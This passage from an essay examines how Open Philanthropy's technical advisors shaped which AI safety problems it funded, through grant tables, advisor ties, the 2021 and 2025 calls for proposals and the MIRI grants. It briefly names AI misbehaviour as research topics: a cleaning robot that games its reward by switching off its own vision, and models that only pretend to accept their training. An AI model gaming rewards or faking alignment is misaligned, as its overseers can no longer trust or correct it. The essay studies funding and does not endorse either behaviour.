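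The choice of judge can also greatly change how proposals rank. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals using only the score from each one's closest expert, the proposals moved an average of 32 places from their ranking by all reviewers. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 places on average.

The NIH comparison fails most clearly on panel size. A typical panel had 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, so a close reviewer had to persuade many colleagues with other interests. Li measured what happened when close reviewers had slightly more influence on such a panel. The small net gain she found is weak evidence about a funder that gets most of its technical advice from one circle, where there may be nobody to resist a shared preference.

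The reviewers she counted as close to applicants also had weaker ties to them than some of Open Philanthropy's advisors did. Citing someone's work is a mild tie, and the NIH's conflict rules probably excluded many relatives and close colleagues from the discussions she studied. Neither study shows how reviewers judge a housemate or a close friend.

Medical reviewers mostly agree on what a successful project would look like, and later citations give a rough check on their choices. Judging an AI safety project's value, however, depends on beliefs about what future AI systems will be like. Four experts could judge a proposal's technical quality perfectly and still share a mistaken belief about those systems, which neither later citations nor a list of their friendships would reveal.

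## Did the advisors' research tastes decide which problems could be funded?

Open Philanthropy's four named advisors had a lot in common, so a belief they all held could have affected every decision on which the staff consulted them. The most serious worry is that their research tastes decided which AI safety problems could get money at all. A testable form of this worry is that Open Philanthropy would have funded different problems if it had listened to different advisors.

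Advisors' tastes could have decided which problems were funded if advisors wrote the list of problems that the funder wanted solved, scored proposals, or vouched for researchers. If the list mattered most, grants should cluster on the listed problems and neglect others. If scoring mattered most, proposals that advisors doubted should have missed out on funding. If vouching mattered most, grants should have gone to researchers the advisors knew or admired, almost regardless of topic. We can't know which grants would have been made with other advisors, but Open Philanthropy published enough about its grants for a rough check.

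### Five problems for a cleaning robot

A month after Karnofsky announced that AI would be a priority, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot.

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
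- Reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must learn which objects it may throw away, although it can only occasionally ask their owners.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: a robot that learned its habits in offices must notice that they could be dangerous in a factory.

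Four of the six authors were Open Philanthropy's advisors. The other two were John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain.

Karnofsky (2016) wrote a blog post with the same title as the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and disclosed in its first paragraph that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors. He then recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know "what sorts of research we would be most excited to fund". Two days later he added a link to it in his May post on the cause. Applicants could therefore read the paper as a guide to what the funder wanted, and the funder would probably ask the paper's main authors about their applications. In May, Karnofsky had written that staff were working with technical advisors to identify the most important known challenges. The paper may have grown out of that work, but he did not say so.

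The paper expressed a clear research taste. Amodei and colleagues thought it was usually most productive to treat accidents as practical problems with modern machine learning. They thought that starting from extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong goal, could make discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) made the same point on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

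Their treatment of side effects shows this taste in practice. A designer could penalise a robot according to how far the room has changed from its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but this fails when standing still is itself harmful, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also start from a method known to be safe, though not very good, and let the robot improve on it cautiously. A graduate student could build and test any of these ideas within months, whereas MIRI wanted a theory of good reasoning first.

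Karnofsky's list of technical challenges in May had been broader. It included systems that learn people's values, reinforcement learning systems that do not seize control of their rewards or have far-reaching effects, and machine learning that people can understand and that detects changes in its inputs. It also included formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), better theory about what properties powerful AI should have, and the approach in Christiano's blog posts.

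The five problems cover much of this, and scalable oversight is close to Christiano's approach, but value learning, transparency, formal verification and the theory of powerful AI are missing. Staff were already consulting the advisors by May, so the May list was not independent of them either. The four missing topics are still a useful test. If the paper had set the limits of what Open Philanthropy would fund, they should have received little or no money.

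### Eleven grants

The table compares eleven technical grants from 2016 to 2018 with the paper's five problems. It leaves out the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy recommended mainly to gain a partnership. The judgments of fit are rough. "Open" means that the grantees could choose their own AI safety topics. The last column gives only what the funder published.

| Grantee | Date | Sum | Topic | Fit | Advisors' stated role or tie |
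|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, centre led by Stuart Russell | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Aligning AI with human values | Partial | An advisor's opinion would help to settle a forecast |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | Mostly agent foundations | Little | Four advisors reviewed papers; Christiano had worked with MIRI |
| Distill Prize | March 2017 | $25,000 | Clear explanations of machine learning | None | Olah appears as a donor, not as an advisor |
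| Stanford, Percy Liang | May 2017 | $1,337,600 | Robustness, verification, uncertainty, supervision in ordinary language | Close | Two unnamed advisors recommended it |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2,400,000 | Flexible | Open | Advisors praised its leader; some doubted his plan |
| UC Berkeley, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | Robots with badly specified objectives | Close | None |
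| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support | Little | Advisors skeptical on balance |
| Ought | May 2018 | $525,000 | Combining human and machine reasoning | Close | Christiano backed it and gave it money |
| AI Fellowship, seven PhD students | 2018 | About $1,245,000 | Chosen by the fellows | Open | None |
| Stanford, Dan Boneh and Florian Tramer | 2018 | $100,000 | Machine learning security | Partial | None |
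| UC Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | November 2018 | $1,145,000 | Generative models for robustness and interpretability | Partial | None |

These grants total about $18 million. The three close fits received $3.3 million, or 18 per cent. MIRI, whose main programme the advisors liked least, received $4.25 million, or 24 per cent. Adding the partial fits raises the five problems' share to 56 per cent, mainly because of Russell's centre.

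All four topics missing from the paper also received money. Value learning was the main subject of Russell's centre, Liang planned work on verification, and MIRI worked on theory. Interpretability received part of the Abbeel and Tamar grant, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018) describes as support for students working on classifiers, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. None of the eleven grants was mainly for safe exploration, though one of the seven fellows, Felix Berkenkamp, studied how robots can learn without endangering themselves or others. In these years, then, grants were not limited to the paper's topics, and not every topic in the paper got its own grant.

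A close fit is also weak evidence of the advisors' influence. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had already done much work on safe exploration and distributional shift. A funder with quite different machine learning advisors would probably have found work on the robustness of AI systems worth supporting too.

The advisors seem to have had the least influence on the largest grant in the table. Open Philanthropy (2016) had discussed supporting Russell several times and began talking about a centre after making AI a priority that year. It thought he was more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority. It also expected a centre at a major university to attract researchers and secure a place for safety work within computer science. The advisors did not visibly choose the centre and appear only in a forecast of its success, which gave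 a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one relevant advisor would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

### Grants that went ahead despite doubts

The grants to Liang and the Montreal institute are the best test of whether advisors' scores decided the outcome, because in both cases some advisors disagreed with the applicant.

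The two advisors who recommended Percy Liang's grant disagreed with him, and with each other, about the value of some parts of his proposal. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) attributes the disagreements largely to different intuitions about which directions were promising. The staff preferred to leave his agenda open and let him, the advisors and other grantees argue about it over the following years. They also mentioned that Liang had once persuaded Dewey, who had been doubtful, that a line of research was likely to be useful.

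Open Philanthropy gave $1.6 million to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. According to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), these were the full amounts the three professors said they could use productively. Some advisors had reservations about Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was "not especially concerned", since it expected researchers in a new field to disagree, and it left him free to change direction. It would have thought the grant worthwhile even if he had followed his original plan exactly.

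Both cases count against the idea that an advisor's taste in problems could block a grant. But Liang and Bengio were eminent, and the advisors admired Bengio and his Montreal laboratory. A less famous applicant with an equally doubtful plan might not have received the same freedom. Open Philanthropy did not publish the proposals it turned down, so its grant pages cannot show whether this happened.

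The advisors also had influence after the money arrived. Open Philanthropy would consider their opinion when deciding whether to renew Liang's grant. For Bengio's grant in Montreal, it would consider their opinion along with the impressions of others in the field. Open Philanthropy would probably not renew that grant if Bengio spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising. A professor who wanted a second grant therefore had some reason to choose research the advisors favored. There is no evidence that either man did so, and both had other sources of support.

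Conversations before a grant may have mattered as much as scores. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Liang $25,000 to spend time on its process before it decided on the larger sum. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Dewey (2017) said that he was making similar planning grants to other professors. He called the approach "relationship-based" and said that Open Philanthropy's interests were a little unusual and hard to communicate. Applicants could learn what the staff valued before writing a proposal, so a proposal that the advisors liked may already have reflected the staff's views.

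### Trust in one advisor

Ought is the clearest case of an advisor's taste deciding a grant. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, had founded the small nonprofit to use machine learning to help people think. It planned to study amplification, which means breaking a hard question into parts and dividing them between people and machines, in a way that keeps the whole system serving human interests as the machines do more of the work. Open Philanthropy referred readers to a blog post by Christiano for an explanation of why this mattered to AI safety.

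Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists four reasons for the grant. The staff thought the research was important and neglected. Christiano was excited by Ought's work, and "we trust his judgement". Stuhlmüller seemed ready to change his plans if problems arose. There were also a few minor signs that Ought was well run, such as its place in a Stanford start-up programme. Open Philanthropy did not expect Ought to produce many academic papers, so ordinary peer review would provide little evidence of quality.

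Christiano had developed the idea, recommended the people working on it and given them money himself. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was both an advisor and a donor. His gift makes a financial motive very unlikely, but it also shows how committed he was to the approach. Open Philanthropy planned one useful check, a yearly review of Ought's progress by Dewey and "another technical advisor", which probably means someone other than Christiano.

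Support for Ought remained concentrated. Of the roughly $3.8 million in new donations that Ought (2020) announced, about 92 per cent came from Open Philanthropy ($2,593,333) and Christiano ($900,000). Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, gave $150,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $100,000, so Ought also had some independent support. With other advisors, Open Philanthropy would probably not have recommended $3.1 million over two years for this programme. That is a substantial effect on one line of research, though the sum was a small part of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety.

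Personal knowledge may also have played a part at Stanford. Steinhardt's website lists several papers he wrote with Liang. Two of them, both from 2018 and written with Aditi Raghunathan, are about proving that an AI system will resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. Liang's proposal included robustness to such attacks as a topic. In 2018, Raghunathan, who was Liang's doctoral student, was also one of seven people chosen from more than 180 applicants for the AI Fellowship.

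These are ordinary professional ties, and major conferences accepted both papers, which is independent evidence that the work was good. Steinhardt may have had no part in either award, but if he did, he was judging people who shared his methods as well as his topic. Open Philanthropy gave the fellows broad freedom to decide what research was most valuable, and the other winners' interests ranged from poker to how people learn language.

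The grants to Berkeley also went to a connected group. Dragan and Abbeel were among the professors at Russell's centre in 2016, and each later shared in a separate grant. The three Berkeley grants in the table make up 45 per cent of the total, a concentration that follows Russell's network more than that of the four advisors. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), on the grant to Levine and Dragan, mentions no advisor.

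Some advisors received money for their own research. Steinhardt's 2019 grant paid students to work on robustness, value learning and ways of combining different people's preferences, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019). He and three colleagues also received $2,351 for technology costs in a study of robustness. Open Philanthropy noted that it does not usually publish pages for contractor agreements, so its public grants may be an incomplete record of the work it paid for, including work by its advisors.

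### Who wrote the calls for proposals?

Open Philanthropy relied more heavily on a written list of research directions in October 2021, when it invited proposals on AI alignment. Applicants could request up to $1 million for up to two years. Proposals had to involve work with deep learning systems and fit one of four directions: measuring risks, improving the use of human feedback, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest.

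Two of the four original advisors, Steinhardt and Olah, helped write these descriptions. Asya Bergal, who ran the call with Beckstead, listed Steinhardt as a co-author on measuring risks, the staff member Ajeya Cotra on human feedback, and the researcher Owain Evans on truthful AI in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). Bergal and Beckstead (2021) explained in *Interpretability* that Olah had written that description and that they had posted it themselves so he would not have to answer comments.

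Olah wanted researchers to "reverse engineer" neural networks, and he required their work to connect a network's internal numbers to algorithms that a person can understand. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a looser account of the whole. He expected most of the work to resemble Circuits, a series of articles on this method that he had helped to lead, though he was open to other ideas. A researcher who wanted to explain a system's individual decisions without reverse engineering the network would have struggled to qualify.

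Olah said the main weakness of his approach was its focus on small structures, because the approach might never work on large models. The largest circuit anyone had decoded involved about 50,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. He also thought that the best-understood network was only about 30 per cent decoded. An expert with a stake in a method often knows its faults best. Christiano, who had not worked in the area, said he was "very excited" about this kind of research, so one of the funder's original advisors was now endorsing another's programme.

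In August 2021, Open Philanthropy published a draft of its call and invited comments, but warned that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. The final call describes two rounds of evaluation but does not name the evaluators or include a rule on conflicts of interest. It asked applicants to explain how their project would reduce the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause humanity to lose most of its influence over the future.

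The call led to grants totalling $15,700,072, which Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) later gives as $16,604,737. Open Philanthropy listed five recipients for interpretability, all at universities and none at Anthropic, where Olah then worked. One of them, Ruth Fong of Princeton, was a 2018 AI fellow and had already been studying the internal workings of neural networks. Michael Wellman, one of two recipients for measuring risks, had been a collaborator at Russell's centre. The call therefore reached many new people, but also some whom Open Philanthropy already knew.

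The 2021 call is better evidence of a list's influence than anything from 2016. Karnofsky had offered *Concrete Problems* as a guide, while the call required proposals to fall within its four directions. Agent foundations was ineligible unless a researcher could tie it to deep learning. Other grants from Open Philanthropy were still possible, but the people who wrote the topic descriptions did decide which problems qualified for this $16 million programme.

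Scalable oversight had a clear successor in the work on human feedback, and reward hacking reappeared under the topic of measuring risks. Side effects and safe exploration were no longer separate topics, though they probably would have been if the 2016 advisors had simply defended an old list. Steinhardt and Olah seem to have changed their priorities as language models became the most important systems.

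The same habit shaped the fellowship. On its page of suggested topics, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that its citations seemed to over-represent recent papers, deep learning papers and authors its staff had talked to. It strongly expected fellows to find very different work. Students could allow for this bias once warned, but few would spend years on a topic missing from a funder's own reading list.

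In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed 21 research areas in five groups, including tests of whether a model only pretends to accept its training. The staff drew up the list "in consultation with our technical advisors" and planned to spend about $40 million in five months. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and newcomers to a topic could apply. A list of 21 areas is less likely than the earlier list of four to exclude a good idea. But advisors still helped to choose the areas, and all the research they had in mind concerned modern machine learning systems.

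Britain's AI Security Institute has spread the cost among many more backers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with more than £15 million. It later announced the first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and government bodies and charities from several countries.

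A wide coalition of backers makes it harder for one group's research tastes to decide everything. It also creates a different conflict of interest, because companies are helping to pay for research on the safety of products they sell. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the money. Backers do not necessarily choose the grantees, but all the companies have reason to prefer research that makes their current systems easier to sell over research that might show they should not build the next one.

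### Other reasons for the same pattern

The grants also fit the possibility that Open Philanthropy chose advisors who already agreed with it. It had met three of the four through effective altruism, and some limits on its funding clearly came from its own mission. In May 2016 Karnofsky gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality caused by AI, because he expected these harms to develop gradually, be less extreme and attract more attention from others. Amodei and colleagues also left privacy, fairness and economics to other researchers, but Open Philanthropy would probably have done the same whoever advised it.

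On technical research, though, the advisors seem to have influenced the funder. Karnofsky had once given significant weight to the argument that AI would change too much for early technical work to be useful. He changed his mind partly because, with his advisors' help, he had come to think transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and partly because of conversations about open technical problems. A year later, Dewey said a major test for any project was whether it would be useful if machines reached general human-level ability within about 20 years.

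That test favoured research on deep learning, since the four advisors had strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help in such a case. The advisors' forecast may therefore have influenced funding more than their list of five problems did, and it affected proposals that no advisor read.

A wish for standing among mainstream researchers explains the university grants better than any taste in problems. The Liang grant was meant to make technical progress, train younger researchers and help establish the field, and the gifts to Levine and Dragan had almost the same aims. If prestige and training were the main purpose, we would expect Open Philanthropy to have picked famous professors and let them choose their topics, which is largely what it did in Montreal. But the advisors also influenced that choice, because their praise for Bengio and his laboratory was some of the evidence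 the staff used.

A shortage of other proposals is the weakest rival explanation. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that he saw few projects ready for immediate funding, but the 2015 competition and the 2018 fellowship both drew far more applicants than they could fund. Dewey also reported in 2017 that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. A shortage explains the first grants to MIRI and Russell better than the later ones, and it may still have existed for unusual research, which few people were proposing.

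The staff also had research tastes. Dewey investigated most of the smaller grants in the table, and the reasoning for some of them does not mention any advisor. Open Philanthropy supported the machine learning security work at Stanford because it considered Tramer a very strong student and wanted to give the field "a small nudge". It also wrote that the possible benefit to interpretability, Olah's subject, was not a major consideration in its support for the Distill Prize, and estimated a 60 per cent chance that the prize would have run equally well without its help.

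But Dewey's tastes were not fully independent of the advisors'. In his 2017 talk he named reward learning and reliability as the priorities for technical research, after conversations with MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, academics, and technical advisors at OpenAI and DeepMind. None of the four named advisors worked at DeepMind, so Open Philanthropy had apparently begun to consult others. Dewey also said he was "really optimistic" about Christiano's idea of AI that takes the actions its overseer would approve of. He had been a research associate at MIRI, so if his background had determined his views, he would probably have been more favorable to agent foundations.

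Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it and its advisors shared the intuition that safety research worked best in close contact with the most advanced work on AI capabilities. For this reason, it counted MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning against MIRI. Two of the advisors worked at leading companies, so their advice matched their own career choices, though they may have joined those companies because they already held this view. The same intuition supports the OpenAI grant, which was larger than all eleven grants in the table combined. This is the decision that different advisors, such as academics who distrusted the companies, would have been most likely to change.

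### Different judges, different sums

Open Philanthropy funded research that most of its advisors doubted, which is the main evidence against the claim that their tastes decided which problems could be funded. It supported MIRI partly for the sake of variety, and thought that some people in the field should concentrate on how standard methods could go wrong.

The 2015 competition also supported a wide range of work, including policy projects that Open Philanthropy would probably not have chosen. This breadth helps Open Philanthropy's defense less than it seems to, because Amodei was only one of many reviewers. The comparison suggests that a broader panel chose a broader set of problems, though the competition's purpose and budget pressure also affected the mix.

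The grants to MIRI come closest to a test of this question, because different people judged the same institute a year apart. The four advisors' doubts helped keep the 2016 grant to a third of the maximum that Open Philanthropy considered. In 2017, one enthusiastic outside reviewer was the main reason MIRI's annual support rose to five-sixths of that maximum. Open Philanthropy added that it would not normally offer a similar grant to a laboratory based on such a review alone, and that MIRI's long history with the subject and its shared values also mattered.

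Open Philanthropy's two decisions to fund MIRI are an imperfect test of the advisors' influence, because the academics in 2016 never saw the result that impressed the new reviewer. They are still good evidence that other advisors would have changed how much money some problems received. They are much weaker evidence that other advisors would have changed which problems were funded at all, since MIRI received money both times.
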